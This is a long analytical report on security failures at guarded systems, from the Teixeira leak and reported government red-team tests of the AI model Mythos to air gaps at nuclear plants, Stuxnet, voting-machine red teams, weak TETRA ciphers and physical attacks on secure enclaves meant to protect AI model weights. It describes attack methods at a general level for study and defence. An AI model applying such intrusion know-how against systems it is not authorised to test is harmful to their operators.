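Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain computer systems for an intelligence unit, the 102nd Intelligence Wing. The job was not unusual, but it required a top secret clearance and access to JWICS, so he needed no hacking skill to get hold of secrets. Over many months he posted classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to chat groups on Discord, a platform popular with video game players. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread to other sites and reporters had begun to write about them.

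The Air Force's Inspector General published an investigation of the unit that December. It held Teixeira primarily responsible, but found that people around him had seen warning signs and not acted on them properly. Colleagues had noticed him reading intelligence unrelated to his work. In September 2022 someone saw him writing down classified information on a piece of paper. A supervisor spoke to him, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he had shredded it. The following month he asked such detailed questions at an intelligence briefing that his superiors told him to stop looking into the subject. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his work.

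Some members of his chain of command knew of up to four such incidents. The Inspector General concluded that three people understood their duty to report what they knew to security officials but deliberately did not report everything, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The investigators thought the leaks would probably have ended several months sooner if any of the three had come forward. They found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing the material on.

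The unit's own practices had also blurred the rules on access. A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets at a given level, but they are supposed to see a particular secret only if their work requires it, a condition known as "need to know". The unit had invited its technical staff to intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. These briefings exposed them to more secrets than they needed and made it awkward to ask why an airman from the computer staff was reading about Ukraine.

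At night, a small crew looked after the building with little supervision, and its members could be alone for hours. Nobody monitored what they printed. Even a strict ban on removable drives does not stop people from printing documents or copying them by hand.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, including the wing's commander, and took the intelligence mission away from Teixeira's group for a time. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

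The CIA's centre had too few records to detect a theft, whereas in Teixeira's case three people in Massachusetts noticed his behaviour in person. The failure came afterwards, when they had to decide whether to get a colleague into trouble. More monitoring software would have helped the CIA, but it would not have made those three people report him. It could have bypassed them by alerting officials elsewhere, but those officials would still have had to judge whether an airman's curiosity was sinister, and they would have known him less well than his colleagues did.

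Background checks presumably keep out some people who would misuse secrets, but they assess a person at only one point in time. Both men were insiders with a legitimate reason to be on the network. Companies that build advanced AI face the same difficulty, since some of their staff need access to the models that an insider might steal.

### Warner's statement about Mythos

In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner said that an AI model called Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, and he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The American company Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

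Warner made the remark on 11 June at the Senate Banking Committee hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026), which was about innovation and competition. The four witnesses came from an industry association and three policy research organisations, so none of them could speak for the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing that the government should require developers to have powerful models tested before release. The remark reached a much wider public when *The Economist* quoted it. Social media users then turned it into a false claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

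Unnamed officials soon gave a milder account. One told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had jointly tested highly sensitive government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The official said Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, reported that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. This official described the work as a red-team exercise on internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

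Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, also thought readers should not take Warner's words literally. He wrote that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and he regretted quoting the senator without caveats. He was judging what was likely and did not claim to have seen the results.

If Warner's version is right, the safeguards on these systems failed almost everywhere, whereas the officials describe only weaknesses that a capable attacker might or might not have been able to use. Warner receives classified briefings, but he was repeating a conversation from memory in support of a policy. The officials may know more about the test, but they also have reason to play down an embarrassing result. Without a public statement from Rudd or a published summary of the test, the officials' milder account is safer to rely on, because every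 version of the story includes at least those weaknesses.

The parties have not published the details that would settle the matter, such as how many systems the testers tried, how serious the flaws were and what access the testers started with. The starting access matters most. The testers presumably ran Mythos from inside the networks, or with help from people who had access to them. If so, the result would be little evidence about whether an outsider could get in, but it would be a warning about what an insider, or code brought in on a drive as agent.btz was, might do once inside.

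Even on the milder account, the operators of these networks have reason to worry. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found Mythos substantially more capable at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. Other models could probably find such flaws too. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the Trump administration that Mythos was "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models, including freely available ones, for security audits. They were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, so they had a motive to stress that other models could do the same work.

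In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, citing national security, and the company withdrew the models. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, the latest version, although the agency may have been able to keep using earlier ones. The official who spoke to Joshi said the agency's red teams had lost Mythos altogether, because they had been using it under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders early access. If so, within weeks of showing what Mythos could do, the red teams lost one of their best tools for finding flaws before an enemy did.

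Flaws also have to be fixed once they are found. *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, notes that many older and custom-built systems are hard to modernise. Its experts recommend that organisations improve detection and divide up their networks now, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, while they plan longer upgrades.

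Repairs can take a classified network out of service. In November 2026 the NSA's classified communications network went down, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the outage to work on patching PHP, software commonly used to run websites. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the problem appeared to be over by 20 November. A classified network can depend on the same software as an ordinary website, and its operators face the same dilemma over updates as the weapon programmes do.

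## Air gaps and guarded sites in industry and nuclear power

An air gap is meant to ensure that nobody can reach a system over the internet. Operators of power stations, waterworks and factories have more reason than most to want one, because their control systems may be 10 to 30 years old and lack the capacity to run modern security software. An air gap keeps out worms that spread at random and criminals who scan the internet for easy targets, even when the machines behind it are full of known flaws.

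Sometimes an air gap fails because somebody has connected the control system to another network, perhaps years ago and for a good reason, and the people relying on the gap don't know. In other cases the gap is real, but staff and contractors have to carry data, software updates and equipment across it, and malicious code can travel with them, as it did onto the American military's classified networks in 2008. Operators can remove a forgotten connection once they find it, but they will always have to bring some things in from outside to maintain the plant.

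### How often the gap exists

The best-known figures come from Sean McGurk, who in 2011 ran the US Department of Homeland Security's centre for coordinating responses to cyberattacks. He testified under oath that in hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies, the department had never found a control network separate from the company's business network, which staff use for things like email and accounts. On average, the assessors found 11 direct connections between the two networks, and in extreme cases up to 250.

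McGurk also told the hearing, which the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published as *Cybersecurity* (2011), that the assessments were voluntary. His teams had done 75 in the past year, some at companies that had already suffered an intrusion. A company with a properly isolated plant might never have asked for one, so the figures don't measure what share of all plants had connections. McGurk also did not say how many of the companies had believed they had none. But if hundreds of assessments found no control network that was separate, an operator who hasn't looked for connections has little reason to assume there aren't any.

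Eric Byres, a control engineer, quoted McGurk's figures in a 2013 column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, in which he called the air gap a myth and a fairy tale. Byres worked for Tofino Security, which made firewalls for industrial networks, so he had a commercial interest in persuading operators that isolation does not work, but readers can check his main argument for themselves. A modern plant needs a steady supply of information from outside, such as software fixes, new control instructions from an engineering consultant, or an improved product recipe from the laboratory. If the company unplugs the network cable, engineers bring these in on laptops and flash drives, which Byres considered harder to manage than a network connection and just as easy to infect.

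Byres also pointed out that manufacturers had stopped recommending air gaps. Siemens had advised customers to protect one line of controllers with either an air gap or other security measures, but dropped the air gap from its advice a few months later. Its director of industrial security services said publicly that the completely isolated control system "is history". This is weaker evidence than McGurk's, because manufacturers who sell networked equipment and remote support have their own reasons to want customers' systems connected.

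Byres used "air gap" to mean complete isolation from the outside world. By that definition, a plant loses its air gap as soon as an engineer brings in a flash drive, which helps explain why he thought almost none existed. However, a plant that uses flash drives but has no network connection still keeps out attackers who cannot get code onto one of those drives. Byres allowed exceptions for trivial systems, such as his home thermostat, and perhaps for extremely dangerous ones. His understanding was that nuclear plants truly isolated their reactor controls, but he did not claim to have checked.

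Some operators connect their machines to the internet without even a business network in between. At *Fully Operational*, a congressional hearing on industrial security, the journalist Kim Zetter (2025) said that a researcher who scanned the internet in 2013 found 30,000 systems that anyone could open without a password. They included two hydroelectric plants in New York and the ventilation controls for underground miners in Romania. As late as 2021, every computer at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, was connected to the internet without a firewall, and all of them apparently shared one password for remote access.

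Other companies say they have separated their networks but hesitate to rely on that separation in an emergency. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Within about an hour the company had shut down its 5,500-mile fuel pipeline, which stayed closed for nearly a week. The chief executive later explained that the company had feared the ransomware would spread from the business network to the control network. Colonial told the Associated Press that it had segmented the two, with barriers to limit the traffic between them, but Zetter thinks the shutdown suggests the company was less confident in those barriers than its statement implied. Her inference is reasonable, but a cautious operator might stop a pipeline over even a small chance of losing control of it.

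### The worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer got into the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. The plant's staff had believed that its firewall protected the network, according to OODA Loop's (2003) summary of an investigation by the news site SecurityFocus.

The staff were right about the firewall itself. It blocked the kind of traffic that Slammer used, according to a notice that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's reactors, sent to other operators (NRC, 2003). But a consultant who supplied software to the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a direct line into its corporate network that bypassed the firewall. Slammer infected the consultant's company, spread over that line into FirstEnergy's corporate network, and from there reached the plant.

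The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could not communicate with one another. At 4:50 that afternoon the operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which they would use to monitor pressure and temperature during an accident, and did not get it back for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 they had also lost the plant process computer, which was out for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

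FirstEnergy had missed two chances to prevent this. In February 2002 the NRC had issued a security order that alerted operators to outside connections that bypass their protections. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. The engineers also did not know that Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw Slammer used six months before the worm arrived. If an inspector had asked whether the company had acted on the order, it could have truthfully said yes while the consultant's line was still in place.

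Afterwards, FirstEnergy told its network staff to document every external connection, which suggests nobody had a complete list. It installed the missing fix and put a second firewall between the corporate network and the plant. It also began filtering data entering the plant as strictly as data entering the company, and set up a process for engineers to review and install security fixes.

The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the worm had not affected the systems that control and protect the plant. This was partly luck, as the reactor contained no fuel and had been offline for almost a year, since workers found a hole in the steel cap over it. The display system also had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect. But part of the explanation is that nuclear plants must either isolate their safety-related systems or give them "send-only" communication with other systems,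 as the NRC noted in a press release about the case (NRC 2003).

A send-only link lets a safety system pass its readings to a screen elsewhere but lets nothing back in. Engineers can build one with a transmitter on the protected side and only a receiver on the other, so that a wrong setting cannot reverse it. Staff can then monitor the reactor constantly without giving a worm a way in through the link. Software updates have to travel in the opposite direction, so the operator still needs a careful procedure for bringing them in.

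Edward Markey (2003), a congressman from Massachusetts, disputed that safety was unaffected. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, he asked whether the display system had not been created because monitoring equipment failed in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and why plants ran it if it did not matter to safety. He also warned that, although this plant was defueled, future worms would not attack only defueled plants.

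Markey was right about the fuel. Operators dealing with an accident would have had a harder job without their main display and would have relied heavily on the analogue backup. But his strongest point was about monitoring, and the worm did not reach the systems that protect the reactor. He also asked the NRC what would keep other viruses or a deliberate attacker out of those systems, which is a fair question that one random worm's failure to reach them does not settle.

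Chris Wysopal, a security specialist quoted in CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*, said the plant had not violated the cybersecurity guidelines of its regulator, the NRC, and concluded that the guidelines "must be totally wrong". The NRC took seven months to warn other plants, and did not make its recommendations mandatory. An NRC spokesman told CBS that the agency had heard about the infection "through the grapevine", but a SecurityFocus article reposted on the Information Security News mailing list mentions that a FirstEnergy official emailed the NRC about it in April. By October the NRC was running pilot studies, which included attempts to break in, at four of the country's 104 nuclear plants. According to Markey's letter, the studies had found common weaknesses in how the plants had arranged their networks.

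### Where separation held

Another worm, Blaster, infected more than a million Windows computers in August 2003. Schneier (2003), in *Blaster and the Great Blackout*, wrote that the worm did not affect the computers that control power generation and delivery, which operators had insulated from the internet. Slammer had done more damage to the electricity industry that January, when it blocked commands at some utilities, though it caused no outages. Separation evidently varied between utilities and between systems, so no general statement about whether "the grid" was isolated would have been correct.

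Members of Congress asked the NRC about a later incident, a "data storm" that flooded a nuclear plant's network with traffic. The NRC's chairman, Dale Klein (2007), replied in *NRC Response to May 15, 2007, Questions Regarding the Cyber-Security Posture* that the agency had not conclusively determined the source, but that the plant's safety systems had worked as designed.

These cases are good evidence that separation stops accidents and random worms, but weaker evidence that it stops an attacker who targets a safety system. In 2017 attackers targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Zetter says their code could have killed people if they had combined it with an attack on the plant's other equipment. A flaw in the code made the safety system shut the plant down, which alerted the engineers.

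### Crossing a real gap at Natanz

Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had an air gap, but that did not stop Stuxnet. This malicious code was designed to sabotage the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Zetter told Congress that the attackers needed an insider to carry the code in secretly because the computers at Natanz had no direct connection to the internet. The evidence for the insider comes from journalists' reporting, since none of the governments involved has published a full account.

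Stuxnet first infected Natanz in late 2007, according to Zetter, and nobody discovered it until 2010. The engineers knew they were having trouble with the centrifuges but could not find the cause. While the code interfered with the machines, it fed recordings of normal operation to the monitoring stations, and it disabled the safety system that should have shut the machines down. An air gap is meant to keep attackers out and does not reveal one who is already inside. The air gap at Natanz may even have made the engineers slower to suspect their computers.

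The attackers eventually exposed the operation themselves by giving a later version of Stuxnet too many ways of spreading. It travelled far beyond Natanz to computers where other people found it. If the attackers had been more careful, the operation might have lasted longer.

The air gap still made the attack much harder. Besides the insider, the attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and of uranium enrichment, and they built a set of similar centrifuges to rehearse on. In 2025 Zetter judged that Iran could not carry out an operation like Stuxnet, but that it would not need to, because so many American systems are open to the internet. An air gap like the one at Natanz may be enough for a waterworks that mainly faces criminals and random worms, but it did not stop a capable state that was willing to spend years on the attack. The isolated data centres that some people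 propose for AI models could attract the same kind of attacker.

### The break-in at Y-12

An operator with a real air gap still needs guards, fences and locks to keep out people who might carry something across it. Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and had long been considered one of the most secure sites in the country. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three activists cut through three fences and reached, but did not enter, the building where the site keeps its highly enriched uranium. One of them was an 82-year-old nun (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*). They spray-painted slogans on the building and splashed it with human blood (Huotari 2012, *Y-12 camera didn’t work, hammering trespassers mistaken for maintenance*).

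The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms worked but the response failed at almost every step. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. One officer used a movable camera instead, which the rules did not allow, and failed to notice the trespassers although they appeared in the picture. Another silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the activists hammering on the wall assumed they were maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive did not notice them until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

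A senior official thought false alarms may have made the guards at Y-12 complacent. He also blamed the site's heavy use of "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to look at an area when its camera is broken. Such measures are sensible for a night or two, but federal officials believed they could not make the contractor repair equipment while a substitute was in place, and one said that cost could make the substitute permanent.

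The site's own equipment tests missed the problem because staff checked that a device was sending a signal but not that all its features worked. The Inspector General thought that one broken feature would probably have exposed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone if it had been working. Neither security nor maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken.

Since at least 2010, however, quarterly reports had described Y-12's guards and security equipment as performing well, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the site, had given it high ratings based on those reports. The reports drew on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012, the Energy Department's own assessors found a high probability that the site would detect intruders. The Inspector General did not dispute this finding but noted that the review had covered only the alarm system.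 The alarms did go off in July, but the assessors had not examined how the guards would respond.

The officials might have corrected their view using the list of broken and degraded equipment they received every day, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the failures. The Inspector General concluded that the level of confidence in the site's security "was unjustified".

After the break-in, the site repaired most of its critical equipment, though one camera failed again within days of its repair. The site also took steps to reduce false alarms and began to add barriers around the building. The government put the guards and the security equipment, which two companies had managed separately for years, under the same contractor.

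The department then sent inspectors to test the site again. On 29 August, the night before a sample of the guards was due to take a written security test, an inspector found a copy of it in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to a follow-up report by the DOE Office of Inspector General. Many employees had received the test along with its answers, so a good result would have meant little, whatever the motive. The Inspector General found no evidence that the guard company had tried to cheat but doubted contractors' testimony that nobody had meant to, as Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported. In 2004 the Inspector General had reported that two guards saw computer simulations of the scenarios in a test of the site's defences beforehand. The office had also heard of similar conduct at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

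### The prosecution of Sellafield

Sellafield, in north-west England, manages more radioactive waste in one place than any other nuclear facility in the world. In 2024 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prosecuted the state-owned company that runs it for failing to follow its own ONR-approved security plan. The company pleaded guilty to three offences (ONR, *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls*, 2024). It had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its network, and had not arranged annual checks by an authorised tester of either its IT systems or its industrial control systems.

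The offences took place between 2019 and 2023. The court heard that 75 percent of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack, according to NucNet, a nuclear industry news service. Besides the fine, the company had to pay about £53,000 in prosecution costs. The judge took its guilty plea and public funding into account. A larger fine would presumably have come out of money for cleaning up the site.

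ONR said that the failings at Sellafield had been known for a considerable time and that the company had not responded effectively to the regulator's interventions and guidance. The company itself had observed that a malicious insider or a successful phishing attack, in which someone tricks an employee with a fake message, might lead to the loss of important data. In 2023 an ONR inspector noted that ransomware could disrupt work to reduce the site's most serious hazards, and that restoring normal computer operations might take up to 18 months.

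ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses. It did not describe how anyone had searched for an intruder, so the public cannot tell how much weight the finding deserves. Because annual checks were missed, the company lacked, for part of this period, the independent evidence that its own plan required, including evidence about the systems that run the plant. Those checks are mainly meant to find weaknesses, so their absence does not show whether an intruder went undetected.

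ONR acknowledged at the sentencing that new leaders and extra resources had brought improvements over the previous year. After two years of inspections, it returned Sellafield to routine oversight for physical security in 2025 but kept the site's cyber security under "significantly enhanced attention", Computer Weekly reported. *Sellafield inspection ID 53814*, published by ONR in March 2026, found no significant matters that needed immediate action, but it dealt with emergency exercises and part of the site security plan, and its inspectors visited access control points and an incident control centre. In July 2026 ONR (2026) reported sustained improvements at the sites under enhanced and significantly enhanced attention. That is encouraging, but the statement covers a group of sites and does not establish how well Sellafield would now withstand an attack on its computers.

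## Certified equipment and secret designs

The company that runs Sellafield could have hired testers to examine its own network. A county that buys voting machines or a police force that buys radios would find this harder, because the manufacturer usually keeps the design confidential and the buyer has nobody who could take the equipment apart. These buyers rely on a certificate, the secrecy of the design, or both.

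A certificate saves each buyer from repeating a laboratory's work. But the laboratory checks only what the standard requires, so its tests will not reveal a weakness to an attack outside the standard's threat model. A certificate also applies to only one version of a product.

Secrecy inspires confidence because an attacker who doesn't know how a device works has to find out first, which takes time. But secrecy also shuts out independent researchers who might have found a flaw and reported it. If a secret design is certified, the certificate may be the only evidence about its security that a buyer sees.

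### California's review of certified voting machines

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a "top-to-bottom review" of voting systems already certified and in use in the state. Matt Bishop and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, led it. They wrote in *Risks of e-voting* (2007) that manufacturers had often cited confidentiality when people asked for independent reviews of certified systems. Bowen gave the reviewers all the equipment, technical information and source code that her office had.

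The review was meant to cover eight systems. The manufacturers of four chose not to submit them because they did not expect counties to use them after 2007. The manufacturer of a fifth, used in Los Angeles County, did not submit it in time. That left systems from Diebold Election Systems, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia Voting Systems. According to the California Secretary of State, separate teams read each system's source code, studied its documentation and tried to break into it.

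The red teams compromised all three systems. According to Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007), they tested only the equipment and made no assumptions about protective procedures that a county or manufacturer might have added.

The flaws were serious and surprisingly similar across the three systems. Bishop and Wagner reported that malicious code could spread from one voting machine to a county's central election computers and, at the next election, from there to every voting machine in the county. On some systems, a voter could have introduced such code in under a minute while voting. Many of the flaws came from elementary mistakes, such as one manufacturer building its own name into its product as a password.

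Blaze (2007) led a team that read more than 800,000 lines of Sequoia's code in less than two months. In *California voting systems code review now released*, he wrote that he was struck by the "utter banality" of most of the flaws. People had worried that a dishonest manufacturer might hide a backdoor, but Blaze thought the ordinary mistakes made one largely unnecessary. Horning (2007) quotes Bishop's warning that the results were a "lower bound" on the flaws, since every team felt it had too little time.

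Blaze could not explain how the systems had passed certification. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who had taken part in the review, attributed it to a lack of substantial security testing. The companies that certified voting systems mostly tested whether they worked and whether voters, including disabled voters, could use them. The certificates may therefore have been accurate about what the companies had tested, but election officials had relied on them in good faith as evidence of security, which hardly anyone had examined.

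### The manufacturers' objections and the state's decision

Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) called the review an "unrealistic worst case scenario" and compared it to robbing a bank after someone has removed the front door, guard, tellers and alarm. It said that in a real election, officials would have put tamper-evident seals on the machines, kept them in guarded warehouses with cameras, and tested them beforehand. Hart InterCivic (2007) likewise said that election security depends on people and procedures as well as technology. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* reported that Hart also objected to the reviewers' "unfettered access" to its documents and source code, and that Diebold had similar concerns.

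Some election officials agreed with the manufacturers. Steve Weir, who headed the state association of election officials, said that giving hackers this access was "like giving a burglar the keys to your house". Schneier (2007), in *California Voting Machine Audit Results*, replied that it was more like giving burglars the lock's plans and installation manual, and that a good lock would still keep them out.

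Schneier's comparison is the better one. The objection about source code was also weak because, as ABC News reported, the reviewers had found that attacks on Sequoia's machines required no knowledge of the source code. Sequoia itself agreed that testers should know the system well to imitate a patient or well-funded attacker.

The objection about missing safeguards is stronger than the similar complaints from weapon programme officials, because the reviewers had deliberately left the safeguards out. They showed that the machines were not secure without them, but not that someone could have changed the result of a Californian election without being caught. Sequoia argued that its printed record of each vote, together with proper audits, would prevent or expose every attack the red team had described. But that works only where officials do such audits, and Bishop and Wagner counted only 16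 states that required them. Blaze also doubted that better procedures could make up for such weak software.

Sequoia's reply also shows how little the federal standards demanded. Investigators in Alameda County had earlier noted that one of its machines used fixed encryption keys. Sequoia answered that the standards allowed this and that the machine therefore met the required level of security. Bishop and Wagner described a system in which every machine with the same software had the same keys, and called this an obvious flaw.

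Certification may even have kept older software in use, because customers may have to wait for the next certificate however quickly a manufacturer can fix a flaw. Sequoia said that it already had a newer, federally certified version that encrypted all passwords, but that California had certified an old one, whose documentation recommended Windows 98 or ME for some computers.

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three manufacturers' systems and then approved them again with conditions. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reported that counties could use Diebold's and Sequoia's electronic voting machines only for early voting and, on election day, for disabled voters, with one machine per polling place. Officials had to hand-count every ballot cast on these machines. The restrictions on Hart's electronic machines and all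 three companies' paper-ballot scanners were lighter but still included stricter security and audits. The state also banned modems and wireless connections.

Bowen blamed a federal certification process that had not done "an adequate job". But her solution relied heavily on seals, record-keeping and manual counts. Sequoia had said the reviewers should take such safeguards into account, and the state now required them. Most voters would barely have noticed the change, because at least two-thirds of Californians who voted in November 2006 had used paper ballots.

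### TETRA's secret ciphers

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, armies and emergency services use in more than 100 countries. Operators of railways, pipelines and power grids also use it to send data and commands to their equipment. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in 1995 and published most of the standard, but not the ciphers that encrypt messages. Only approved parties, such as radio manufacturers, could see the ciphers, and only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

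Three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue recovered TETRA's secret procedures from an ordinary commercial radio. Their paper, *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), reported five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. One of the critical flaws affected every TETRA network and could let a capable attacker read messages or insert false ones.

The other was in TEA1, the cipher mainly sold for commercial use. ETSI advertised its key, the secret number that unlocks a message, as 80 bits long, but the researchers found a step that cut the key's effective length to 32 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker would have to try at most about 4.3 billion keys, rather than the 280 trillion times as many that 80 bits would allow. Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the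 researchers could find the key on a standard laptop in less than a minute.

The researchers called this a backdoor. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that the cipher had to be weak because export rules would not have allowed a full-strength one. He thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. To answer such claims, the researchers repeated their result on a 1998 laptop, according to Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST*.

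The secrecy harmed customers. An ETSI spokeswoman said manufacturers knew about the shorter key and could have advised their customers. But customers could not check for themselves, and Murgatroyd conceded it is difficult for them to judge whether a private cipher is secure enough. A railway that thought it had bought an 80-bit key had little reason to ask for extra protection.

Murgatroyd also defended the secrecy. He said that governments had strongly recommended it, that ETSI knew of no attacks on TETRA, and that all the flaws except the weakness in TEA1 were in the published part of the standard rather than in the secret ciphers. Midnight Blue had no hard evidence that anyone had used the flaws either, but it answered convincingly that most of the attacks would be hard or impossible to detect.

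His point about the published standard is partly right. Meijer and colleagues agree that people could have found one of the most severe flaws without the ciphers. They suspect that the secrecy around TETRA discouraged researchers from looking, and add that flaws were hard to confirm because equipment was hard to get. But they say two of the other flaws became apparent only after they recovered the secret procedures. Publishing most of the design was therefore not enough to get it properly reviewed.

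Secrecy probably hindered researchers more than it hindered spies. Meijer and colleagues note that a confidentiality agreement restricts academics far more than an attacker willing to break the law. An attacker could steal the documents or, with enough skill, study one of the millions of radios in use. Once that happens, the users are worse off than if the cipher had been public, because the attacker knows its weaknesses and they do not.

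TEA3, a cipher for emergency services outside Europe, illustrates what users gain when a design is published. A cryptographer told Zetter that an unusual component in it looked like a deliberate backdoor. Murgatroyd said British government experts had assured him that the component did not weaken the cipher, but governments may want to read other countries' radio traffic, so their experts' word alone is not very reassuring. Once the details were public, Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, could examine the component with his team. He thought it was badly designed but could not see a way to exploit it. His finding supports the government experts' view, and he had less reason than they did to hide a weakness.

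### ETSI's change of policy and the 2025 findings

Midnight Blue had alerted the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre in December 2021, more than a year and a half before it went public, so that manufacturers and users could prepare. ETSI revised the standard in October 2022 and developed three new ciphers, which it also intended to keep secret. When the findings came out, ETSI (2023) defended TETRA as one of the world's most secure radio standards and said it had started work on improvements before the research.

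Criticism continued, and in Zetter's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* the cryptographer Matthew Green called the idea of secret encryption algorithms "crazy, old-fashioned stuff." In October 2023 the TETRA committee agreed by consensus to publish all the ciphers, old and new. ETSI explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher comes into wide use. In July 2024 ETSI published the specification of TETRA's original authentication procedures, *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms specification; Part 3*.

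ETSI's committee also stated in its 2023 activity report, *Technical Committee (TC) Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical Communications Evolution (TCCE)*, that the vulnerabilities "have all been mitigated". Two years later, Midnight Blue reported that the fix for the critical flaw affecting every network did not work. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) adds that networks running TEA1 alongside a stronger cipher can expose the traffic the stronger cipher protects.

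The researchers also examined end-to-end encryption, an extra layer for the most sensitive users, such as special forces. Murgatroyd had recommended it in 2023 to people who needed high security. The researchers found that one option in a popular product from the manufacturer Sepura had a key deliberately weakened from 128 bits to an effective 56. Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* quotes reporting that ETSI had endorsed the solution. Other manufacturers' products may differ, and users of Sepura's product need to check which option they have.

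### Secure enclaves and physical access

Manufacturers of secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), do publish a threat model, and in 2025 several research teams showed how much it leaves out. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, writes that cloud services, AI companies, banks and defence contractors all rely on enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The manufacturers assure customers that their data stays secret even if an attacker has taken full control of the server's operating system.

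In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which describes an attack on enclaves in modern servers. The attack works against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even when SEV-SNP has an added defence called Ciphertext Hiding. An attacker needs physical access to the server (SecurityWeek) and equipment that costs less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

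The researchers obtained secret keys from the enclaves, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. Some were attestation keys, which are used to sign a statement that an enclave's hardware is genuine and its protections are on. The enclave can provide this statement, called an attestation, before a customer sends it confidential data. The researchers showed that someone with stolen attestation keys could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI programs without any enclave protection. A customer who relied on the attestation would not know the protection was missing.

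SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, because both consider physical attacks of this kind outside their threat models. This is a legitimate answer to the charge that the products are defective. An enclave can still stop an attacker who has taken over the operating system remotely, which is a much more common danger than someone opening the server.

This answer is less satisfactory for a customer who wants protection from the machine's owner, who can open it at any time. A technician can also open it, as can an intruder who gets past the guards. A customer who reads only the general promise may not realise that it doesn't cover attacks by these people.

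This matters for AI because confidential computing is a leading proposal for protecting model weights, and RAND recommends it. A developer can encrypt weights while they are stored or sent, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model. An enclave is meant to protect the decrypted weights, even in another company's data centre. But a state could recruit someone who works there, and the manufacturers explicitly exclude that kind of attacker from their threat models.

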